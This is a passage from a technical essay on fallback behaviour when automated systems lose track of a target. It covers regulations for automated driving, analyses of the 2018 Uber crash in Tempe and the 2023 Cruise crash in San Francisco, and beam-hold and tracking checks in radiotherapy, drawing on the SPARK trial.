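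Under ISO 21448, engineers first identify known hazardous scenarios and change the design to reduce the risk. For low sun, they might add a radar, lower the speed, or make the system hand over to the driver when the camera image deteriorates. They then test widely to find hazardous scenarios that nobody had thought of, and keep watching for more after the cars are on sale. The work ends when the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits identity switches better than a search for broken parts does, because test engineers who know which vehicle is which can find switches that the car would never detect.

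Neither standard appears to set a specific requirement for track identity, such as a maximum rate of identity switches or a check that the lead vehicle is still the same one. A manufacturer has to identify the danger in its own analysis and decide how much protection is enough.

Regulation No. 157 requires the system to issue a transition demand when it detects an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, even if nothing in the car is broken. The same applies when it detects a failure, which includes the loss of a single sensor. The system must also check itself continuously for failures and for a reduced detection range. Neither check would detect a switch to the lorry, so the car would not ask the driver to take over.

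### When nobody can take over

Regulation No. 157 accepts that a system with a severe failure may no longer meet its requirements, but the system must still aim for a safe handover to the driver. A driverless car has no one to hand over to, so its system has to deal with the failure by itself until the car has stopped. Stopping from 130 km/h takes nine seconds at 4 m/s², and reaching the next exit can take minutes. The car's brakes, steering, sensors, computers and power supply must therefore keep working well enough for that long after a fault. In the taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues, such a car is fail-degraded while it drives to a suitable place and fail-safe once it has stopped there.

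Graceful degradation is a planned series of reduced modes between full operation and a stop. The car of Fu and colleagues works this way. Regulation No. 157 contains a simple version, requiring the system to limit its speed to what its sensors can support in the current conditions. At 130 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 130 m to stop. If fog cuts the detection range to 60 m, the car must be travelling at 88 km/h or less to stop within that range, and somewhat slower once reaction time is included. Slowing down keeps the car useful and lengthens the time budget, but it works only if the system detects that its range has shrunk.

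A driverless car can also request help from a person elsewhere. SAE J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which that person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which the person operates the car. A remote assistant might look at the camera image and confirm that the object blocking the lane is an empty box, or choose a way around a parked lorry, but the car still does the driving.

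This works best when the car can afford to wait. If an answer takes 20 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 280 m before it arrives. A stopped car can wait much longer, although it may be blocking traffic, and its timeout default can simply be to stay where it is. The car must be able to stop without help in any case, because the radio link may fail at the same moment as something else. An assistant can also be wrong, especially if the cameras do not show the part of the scene that matters. (The San Francisco crash in the next section shows how much can depend on what a car registers after a collision.)

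### The 2026 regulation on automated driving systems

The United Nations has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those in cars with no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the responsible UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month later, but the formal treaty notice, issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July, gives governments six months to object. As of October 2026, the regulation is still legally a draft, and it will become binding as Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

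Unlike No. 157, the new regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also replaces the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the outcome was the best possible.

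Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the requirements set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop. It expects the car to be at a standstill with the parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking space. These places differ greatly in risk, so the manufacturer needs to justify its choice well.

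This flexibility is useful because a fixed ten-second wait would be useless in a city shuttle with no driver, but it also makes compliance harder to judge. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, raised this problem about a parallel text for countries outside the UN approval system. It objected that the required standard of a "competent and careful human driver" has no objective measure, and that an absolute ban on causing collisions ignores limits such as obscured sensors. The industry has an interest in looser duties, but the first objection is fair, because an inspector can't measure carefulness the way they can time a ten-second wait.

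The rules are least settled on what changes when a system has no fallback user, meaning a person who must be ready to take over. SAE, the body behind J3016, objected to draft guidance that suggested a lower standard for such systems. Its amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would make systems with and without a fallback user aim to stop in a safe place. Four days later, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14 (UNR text)* (2026) recommended deleting an explanation of how the two kinds of system would differ, on the grounds that the experts had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate.

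The reporting rules leave another gap. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But as SAE pointed out in GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), they need not report a car that reaches it in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane could therefore count as complying with the rules. Authorities might hear about the stop only if it led to a collision or another reportable event.

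China's wording is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the country's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If a car needs a fallback user and that person does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. The UN experts plan at least two more rounds of amendments to their text, with final proposals due by January 2029.

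## The Tempe crash of 2018 and the San Francisco crash of 2023

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her for about 6 m while trying to pull over. Investigators found no broken part in either car that could explain what happened. In both cases the software had lost information it needed, namely how the woman had been moving in Tempe and where the pedestrian was in San Francisco.

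### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Tempe car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. It was dark, but the street lights were on. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

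| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicts that it will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicts that it will travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions |
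| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicts that it will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicts that it will travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Predicts that it will stay still, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognises an imminent collision and begins a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ends the wait, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

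The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. According to the NTSB, the system tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

### How each new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the positions where it had already detected the object and a goal that it assigned according to the object's label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and predicted the path as if the object had just appeared.

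When the software changed the woman's label from "vehicle" to "unknown object" at 5.2 seconds, it had no history from which to calculate her speed. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. At 4.2 seconds it classified her as a vehicle again, and the history restarted. This label lasted long enough for the software to add a goal, but the goal wrongly had her travelling along the road instead of across it. The same thing happened after the software classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds.

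Her actual movement was simple. She entered the lane to the car's left about 3.9 seconds before impact and reached the edge of the car's own lane about 2.4 seconds later. The lane was 4.1 m wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. If the software had extended that movement in a straight line at 3.9 seconds, it would have predicted a conflict while the car was still 74 m away. Stopping from 72 km/h, or 20 m/s, in that distance takes a deceleration of

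20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²,

which is ordinary braking. By the time the software recognised the danger, ordinary braking was no longer enough.

Keeping the history would not have solved everything. The first "vehicle" label lasted 0.3 seconds, in which she walked only about half a metre. That was evidently too little movement to outweigh the software's assumption that vehicles follow their lane. Uber had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

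The Tempe car's software failed in the same way as the camera drone's software when it keeps changing a cyclist's label. Each new label made its prediction treat the same woman as a new object, although this was not an identity switch. The software could have counted the label changes. It made five between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, besides several more in the middle of that period, and a car that slowed down after the third would have gained useful time. It would also have slowed down for many harmless objects if their labels changed as often, but the NTSB gives no figures on how often they did.

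### Action suppression

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In Tempe, this happened 1.2 seconds before impact. The rules for automated lane keeping described in the previous section require a car to act at once when a collision is imminent. Uber's software instead began "action suppression", in which it held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator that this had begun.

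Uber told investigators that the reason was false alarms, which could make its cars brake violently or swerve for hazards that did not exist. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

The rule for what happened after the one-second wait did more harm than the wait itself. The software would then brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. But an emergency was by definition a situation that the software could not resolve within those limits, and another second at nearly full speed would make it worse. The software would therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased by itself during the wait.

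The car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h when the wait began. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 9.0 m/s² on that road, so full braking might just have stopped it in time without the delay that all brakes have.

Even limited braking would have helped. If the deceleration had built up at 20 m/s³, the jerk limit Uber adopted later, and then stayed at 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h instead of 63. It would also have arrived a quarter of a second later, by which time she would have walked another 40 cm. Under the jerk limit in force at the time, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left, so removing the wait without changing that limit would have achieved much less.

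The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticised combining that delay with a rule against braking hard when doing so would only soften an impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Even braking that late slowed the car enough for the woman to walk clear in 17 of 20 variations, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had its own reputation to protect,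 but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

### An alert with 0.2 seconds left

The design left hard braking to the operator. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 m from the woman. Research cited by Exponent, an engineering firm whose review of the San Francisco crash appears in a filing by Cruise (2024), found that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Even if the alert had sounded when the suppression started, a quick driver would only just have begun to brake at impact.

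The arrangement resembled confirm mode, except that the system did not alert its operator until the time budget had run out. Its default response after the timeout was to slow down gently, which could not prevent the collision.

Uber would answer that the operator should not have needed an alert, because her job was to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. To stop in time, she would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. By Exponent's figures, a driver who expected a hazard could have done this, while a surprised driver would have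 braked slightly too late to stop but would still have softened the impact. The design could work with a very good supervisor, but it left no time to respond for one who relied on the car for an alert.

Most people supervise automation poorly, and according to research cited by the NTSB, they are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. She spent a third of the trip's moving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, and it listed the company's weak oversight of its operators among the contributing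 factors.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with new software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber shortened the action suppression in steps before removing it, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard even if this would only soften an impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds.

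In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which case they had to solve. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing only on a 1.6 km loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. A car at 72 km/h needs more than three times as far to stop, so it has to react to objects much further away, where its sensors give less detail. The Pittsburgh result therefore does not show how many false alarms the change would have caused at the speeds Uber drove in Tempe.

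### A pedestrian thrown into the Cruise car's path

The driverless Cruise car crossed Market Street on a green light at about 9:29 p.m., with a Nissan in the lane to its left. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when the Nissan hit her and threw her back in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

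The detailed public evidence comes mostly from Cruise. The company commissioned Exponent's technical review and supplied the data for it, and much of the analysis of what the car did after the impact is blacked out in the public version. The review is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. A safety analysis by Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, draws mainly on the same two documents.

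| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, and within a second the Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right because something is occupying the space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
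| +0.23 | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

Exponent's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by sending a brake command no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. That interval is too short for most human drivers but a long time for a computer. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own and did not consider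 what would happen if the two collided.

### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

The software tracked the pedestrian well until the Nissan hit her, following her under a single track number for more than 35 seconds. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed face down in the road, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. Just before the autonomous car hit her, only one leg was in the sensors' view, bent up and out towards the next lane.

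When the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the collision software correctly detected the impact. It then used the most recent tracking information to work out which part of the car had hit her. This placed her at the side of the car when she was actually in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

The labels made no difference here, although they had mattered greatly in Tempe. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated everything except vehicles and similarly large objects the way it treated pedestrians. Exponent therefore concluded that the inaccurate position, not the intermittent labelling, caused what the car did next.

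### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone, based partly on the place of impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact with the pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop. It treated the supposed side impact as less severe and chose an "outermost lane stop", a minimal risk manoeuvre that takes the car out of moving traffic.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the position as a stopping place. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping and reached 12 km/h with the woman underneath.

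The car's systems registered signs that something was wrong. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software detected her legs briefly but neither labelled nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact, as her body resisted the car's movement. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that a monitor designed to catch faulty equipment reacted, although the equipment was working. The car entered a degraded state, which is Cruise's term for running with a detected malfunction, and this triggered the final stop that ended the dragging.

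Pulling over after a collision makes sense if the injured person is clear of the car. Let p be the probability that the person is under the car or caught on it, D the harm done by dragging them, and S the harm done by staying in the lane. Moving is then the better choice only if

p × D < S.

If dragging a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that moving would drag her is above 0.1 percent. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her cannot be 99.9 percent sure that she is clear.

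Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and investigated before driving on. A driverless car cannot investigate in the same way, but it can wait for a remote assistant. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, two remote assistants noticed the car moving after the impact, and one could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant to verify this. Either way, the car paused for only 0.05 seconds, which was too short for anyone to tell it to stay where it was.

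### The recall and the permit suspension

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA (2023), the federal road safety regulator, said the defect could make a car try to pull over after a crash when it should not. According to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the recall notice on a vehicle-recall site, the company updated its supervised test cars over the air and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Cruise wrote in its public summary of the findings that the update addressed the underlying issues, but it did not explain what a car would now do if it could not find a person it had hit.

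California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead officials. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the chief executive had resigned, Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, and several state and federal investigations were under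 way.

Cruise's managers had concentrated on correcting press reports that blamed their car for a collision that the Nissan's reckless driver had started. The dragging mattered more for judging the safety of the other Cruise cars, because the rule that sent the car to the roadside was part of the software Cruise later recalled.

### When waiting helps and when it harms

Uber's car suppressed braking for one second, which was dangerous because at 70 km/h the delay used up almost 19 of the 22 m that remained. Cruise's car moved when it could safely have waited. It was standing still in the outermost lane, where another minute would have delayed some traffic and exposed the car to a small risk of being hit from behind.

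Engineers at both companies were trying to prevent a real but usually modest harm, either needless hard braking or a car stopped in traffic, but their rules sacrificed the safety of someone in much greater danger. The protective action came too late to help in Tempe, and in San Francisco it caused further injury because the software had lost track of the person it was endangering.

The two cars needed different software fixes. Uber's software discarded earlier positions that were still useful, and keeping them would have let the car brake in time. Cruise's software relied on a track that no longer matched the pedestrian's position, and more history would not have corrected it. The software needed to recognise that the track had become unreliable and keep the car stationary when that happened.

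An instruction to stop, or stay stopped, whenever a person's position or movement is in doubt would have helped both women, but it would be far more disruptive in a moving car than in a stopped one. Software that changes its classification of objects as often as Uber's did could trigger the instruction many times on a single trip, and a car that braked hard each time would be unusable and perhaps dangerous. Collisions with people are much rarer. By its own count, Cruise had driven more than 8 million km before one of its cars was involved in injuring a pedestrian, so a rule that the car must not move after such a collision until a person has checked would have applied once in that distance.

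## Pausing a radiotherapy beam when the tumour is lost

A radiotherapy machine that loses its target can usually stay stopped until someone has checked, as the Cruise car should have done after its collision. The machine treats cancer by aiming high-energy X-rays at a tumour from many directions, so that the dose adds up where the beams cross. Doctors divide the total dose, measured in grays (Gy), into sessions called fractions. If the beam stops halfway through a fraction, the patient's exposure ends at once, and the machine can deliver the rest of the dose later.

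The beam can miss because tumours move. A lung tumour may travel a centimetre or two with each breath, and the prostate shifts as the bladder and rectum change volume. Clinicians traditionally allow for this by also irradiating a margin of healthy tissue around the tumour. Haraldsson, Pommer and colleagues (2026) report in *Commissioning and clinical implementation of an MLC tracking system* that their Swedish hospital adds 7 mm around the prostate. Adding 7 mm all round a sphere 4 cm across makes its volume about two and a half times as large. Following the tumour could allow smaller margins, but a tracking error then does more harm because there is less margin to absorb it.

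### Markers, chest movement and magnetic resonance

Doctors can implant a few small metal markers in or near the tumour because the markers are easier to find on an X-ray image than the tumour itself. *The Kilovoltage Intrafraction Monitoring Real-Time Prostate Cancer Image Guided Radiation Therapy Technology* (Keall, Booth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called KIM that tracks these markers with the X-ray imager already fitted to standard radiotherapy machines. A single image shows a marker's position across the picture but not its depth, so KIM uses earlier images from other angles to estimate where the target is likely to be, then picks the most probable point along the line of sight. In patients, its error was within 1 mm.

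Synchrony, the commercial system that Haraldsson and colleagues tested, tracks tumours that move with breathing. It takes up to six X-ray images per rotation of the machine while an infrared sensor continuously measures the patient's chest movement. A correlation model links this movement to the tumour's position, and each new X-ray image updates the model. A second model predicts the position slightly ahead to compensate for the machine's delay.

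A third kind of machine has a built-in magnetic resonance scanner, which shows the tumour and surrounding organs without adding X-ray dose.

### Gating and tracking

Once the system has located the tumour, it can use the position in one of two ways. In gating, the beam stays in one place and is on only while the tumour is in position. In tracking, the beam follows the tumour, usually by means of a multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that reshape the opening the beam passes through.

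Gating is simpler than tracking but slower. If a tumour is in position for 40 percent of each breath, delivering four minutes of beam time takes ten minutes. *Recent technical advancements and clinical applications of MR-guided radiotherapy in lung cancer*, a review from 2025, describes tracking tests on a moving phantom (a dummy that measures dose) with a delivery efficiency of 83 percent. At that efficiency, delivering the same beam time takes less than five minutes.

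Tracking is more sensitive to delay. A tumour that moves 20 mm up and 20 mm down in a four-second breath averages 10 mm/s, so a beam that lags by 350 milliseconds is 3.5 mm behind on average. According to the review, real-time tracking with magnetic resonance has a delay of 300 to 350 milliseconds, about twice the delay researchers want before they remove the margin for breathing.

Gating relies on beam hold, which the International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Medical electrical system* (2019) defines as cutting the output to almost nothing while keeping the machine ready to resume quickly. An interruption, by contrast, puts the machine in the beam-off state. In normal operation, a gated machine may hold the beam at every breath and resume automatically when the tumour returns. If the system can no longer locate the tumour, resuming automatically would be a guess, so the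 machine should wait for staff, which is refusal in the sense used for the camera drone.

### What happens when a marker goes missing

Haraldsson and colleagues published the limits their hospital set for Synchrony. The first four trigger a pause, and the last sets how long the machine waits before pausing.

| Check | What the software compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | The model's own estimate of its error in three dimensions | 3 mm |
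| Marker distances | Spacing between markers now and in the treatment plan | 3 mm |
| Prediction error (breathing model only) | Forecast position and the position in the new X-ray image | 3 mm |
| Target offset | Current position and planned position | 20 mm |
| Pause delay | Time before an automatic pause | 25 seconds, plus the wait for the next image |

Suppose the shadow of a hip bone hides one of three markers in the prostate. The software may be able to estimate the position from the other two. If it can't, the beam stays aimed at the last measured position until the next image, about four seconds later. In the Swedish tests, the prostate moved at up to 3 mm/s, so the beam could be up to 12 mm off by then, although the prostate rarely moves that fast for long.

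If the next images are no better, the machine pauses automatically. Staff take a new image, check on the screen that each label is on the right marker, and move the treatment couch if the tumour has shifted. They then restart the beam from the point in the plan where it stopped. If they cannot find the markers, they can end the session and finish the fraction another time.

### Two markers confused

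Confusing two markers is a small identity switch, but the planning scan gives the software evidence the cyclist's drone lacked, because it shows how far apart the markers should be. If markers A and B are 25 mm and 30 mm from marker C, swapping their labels makes each distance wrong by 5 mm, which exceeds the 3 mm limit. If the distances are 25 mm and 27 mm, the error is only 2 mm and the swap passes the check. The average position of the three markers is unchanged, so the beam still points at the right place, but any rotation the software calculates will be wrong.

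Mistaking something else for a marker is more dangerous. If the software places marker C 9 mm from its true position, at right angles to the plane of the three markers, its distance from A grows only from 25 to 26.6 mm and its distance from B only from 30 to 31.3 mm. These changes are too small to fail the check, so the average position moves by 3 mm and the beam follows it. Staff would have to notice the error on the image.

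The check can also raise a false alarm, because markers can migrate and the tissue around them can change shape. In *Marker Track*, Guo and Mao (2025) compared scans of a pancreatic cancer patient with two markers and found that the markers had moved closer together over time. A limit of 3 mm tolerates some of these changes but misses small errors.

### A breathing model that no longer fits

A patient who relaxes on the couch may begin to breathe differently, so that the chest moves as before but the tumour settles a few millimetres lower. The infrared sensor detects nothing unusual, so the error shows only in the next X-ray image, when the tumour is not where the model predicted. The system uses small differences to update the model and counts a difference of more than 3 mm towards a pause. If the beam pauses, staff can wait until the breathing is regular again, or take new images and build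 a new model.

The pause delay deserves more attention than the limits in millimetres. With an image about every four seconds, a machine set to wait 25 seconds may keep treating for about 29 seconds after a reading first exceeds a limit. One of the Swedish test plans delivered 6.1 Gy, a prostate patient's dose for one day, in 391 seconds. The machine slides the patient slowly through the beam, and under that plan each slice of the body is in the beam for only about 105 seconds. Twenty-nine seconds of doubtful treatment is therefore 7 percent of the session, but more than a quarter of the exposure for the slice being treated at that moment.

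The beam may well be on target during those 29 seconds, since exceeding a limit raises doubt without proving a miss. A delay also avoids pausing the beam for a movement that soon reverses. However, the delay in the clinical trials of KIM was only five seconds.

### What the standards require

IEC 60601-2-1 is the international safety standard for the electron accelerators that produce radiotherapy beams. Its current edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), was the first to cover beam gating and treatment that adapts to the patient. The standard sets a fail-safe rule by limiting how far a machine's performance may degrade. Beyond those limits, the machine is presumed faulty and an interlock, an automatic safety device, must stop it. The clauses on gating, delay and adaptive treatment all set limits at which interlocks prevent, interrupt or terminate irradiation.

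The standard covers machines that deliver no more than 1 Gy per second. A note in the European version, CENELEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2021), explains that the cap limits the dose a patient can receive before the machine reacts. A machine that takes half a second to react would deliver 0.5 Gy in that time at the maximum rate, but less than 0.01 Gy at the average rate of the Swedish test plan.

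The acceptable amount of movement, in millimetres, is largely a clinical decision. The 2019 technical report advises hospitals to work out the tolerances for their own patients. It covers only tumours that shift or rotate without changing shape, because real-time monitoring of shape changes was still under development.

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine gives more specific advice on tracking with a multileaf collimator in its Task Group 264 report. As Haraldsson and colleagues summarise it, the position signal should be accurate to within 1 mm, with an uncertainty below 2 mm, and for breathing motion the system should update it more than three times a second. The delay from image to adjusted beam should ideally be under half a second. Hospitals should also test the system regularly, prepare fallback procedures with thresholds for action, and avoid reducing margins too early.

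These are recommendations. The Swedish team made only one measurement, in which Synchrony took about 630 milliseconds. They accepted this because the manufacturer allows 1.5 seconds and the prostate does not need such fast tracking. That seems reasonable for a prostate, where the wait of at least two seconds between X-ray images matters far more. The argument would be weaker for a lung tumour.

Staff who check an image after a pause can also trust the system too much, as the Patriot crews did. A newer standard for X-ray guidance, IEC (2025), includes procedures to reduce over-reliance on the equipment.

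### The SPARK trial

SPARK, a phase 2 trial, treated 48 men with prostate cancer at five centres between 2016 and 2018. Each man received a few large doses, for a total of 240 fractions across the trial, while KIM followed the markers. Keall and colleagues report that if the prostate moved more than 2 mm in any direction for five seconds, staff typically paused the beam, repositioned the patient and resumed treatment.

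The men needed a correction in 51 percent of the fractions, and 42 of the 48 needed at least one. In every fraction, the dose that covered 98 percent of the prostate stayed within 5 percent of the plan. The researchers then used the recorded movements to calculate what would have happened without correction.

| Fractions with a deviation above 5 percent, out of 240 | With KIM | Without KIM (calculated) |
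|---|---|---|
| Prostate dose too low | 0 | 13 |
| Rectal dose too high | 0 | 4 |
| Bladder dose too high | 0 | 14 |

About 122 of the 240 fractions were interrupted, and without the interruptions 13 would have given the prostate too low a dose. That is roughly nine interrupted fractions for each low dose prevented, or as few as four if every deviation in the table occurred in a different fraction. Each unnecessary pause takes only a few minutes.

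On average, KIM brought the prostate dose only 1 percent closer to the plan, though in one fraction the improvement was 20 percent. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they count only shifts. When the researchers included rotation, the rectal dose differed from the plan by more than 5 percent in five fractions, and the bladder dose in one, even with KIM.

SPARK had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the pauses made patients healthier. The team that ran it also developed KIM and is now bringing it to market with an industry partner. A randomised trial called MIRAGE, described in the same paper, gives stronger evidence for real-time guidance. Moderate or worse urinary and genital side effects soon after treatment affected 24 percent of men treated with magnetic resonance guidance and gating, compared with 43 percent of those treated with conventional guidance. The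 first group also had margins of 2 mm instead of 4 mm. The smaller margin probably explains much of the difference, although doctors would hesitate to use it without a system that stops the beam when the prostate moves.

### Tracking without markers

Implanting markers requires a separate procedure, so researchers want software that finds the tumour directly. Synchrony's markerless mode identifies a lung tumour by its density and shape. Haraldsson and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.8 mm on a moving phantom, about the same as with markers. In dose tests, 96 percent of measured points agreed with the plan, compared with 74 percent when the machine did not track. Their experience with patients was limited to one lung case in this mode and one prostate case with markers.

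The markerless mode can flag low confidence using its estimated error or the difference between the forecast and the new image, but neither is fully reliable. When the team tested the estimated error with markers, it covered the true error only 69 percent of the time and was only loosely correlated with it (0.49). A pause that depends on this estimate alone will sometimes come too late.

Comparing the forecast with a new image is a better check on the breathing model, but it does not confirm that the software is tracking the tumour. If the software is tracking a blood vessel beside the tumour, the forecast and image will still match, as they did when the drone followed the wrong cyclist. Marker distances would have provided independent evidence, but this mode uses no markers. The hospital therefore restricted it to patients whose tumour was clearly visible on the planning scan and lay about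 1 cm or more from critical tissue. Staff also confirmed the tumour's location before each treatment.

Many newer methods use neural networks. *Patient-specific vs Multi-Patient Vision Transformer for Markerless Tumor Motion Forecasting* (2025) compares networks trained on a single patient with those trained on many, and *TrackRAD2025 challenge dataset* (2025) supplies images for research on tracking with magnetic resonance. A small average error on such images is not enough for deciding when to hold the beam. A network that is accurate in 99 frames out of 100 but gives no warning about the one it gets wrong may be less safe than a cruder network whose confidence drops whenever it is wrong. Clinics therefore need to know how often the error exceeds the margin while the confidence score remains high.

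### The price of a pause

Pausing the beam does little harm in radiotherapy because the effect of the radiation accumulates. A patient who has received 3 Gy of a 6 Gy fraction can receive the other 3 Gy five minutes later, whereas a missile that turns away may have lost its only chance. Turning the beam off is also safe in almost any surroundings, unlike making a drone hover or stopping a car in a traffic lane. A pause of a few minutes makes little difference, but a very long one gives cancer cells time to repair some of the damage.

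The main drawback of pausing the beam is that sessions take longer, which tires patients who have to lie still and lets a hospital treat fewer people each day. New X-ray images also add some dose, although in SPARK all the imaging added at most 1.3 percent to the prostate dose. Keall and colleagues also treated ten of the SPARK patients with tracking instead of gating, and reached a comparable dose more efficiently.

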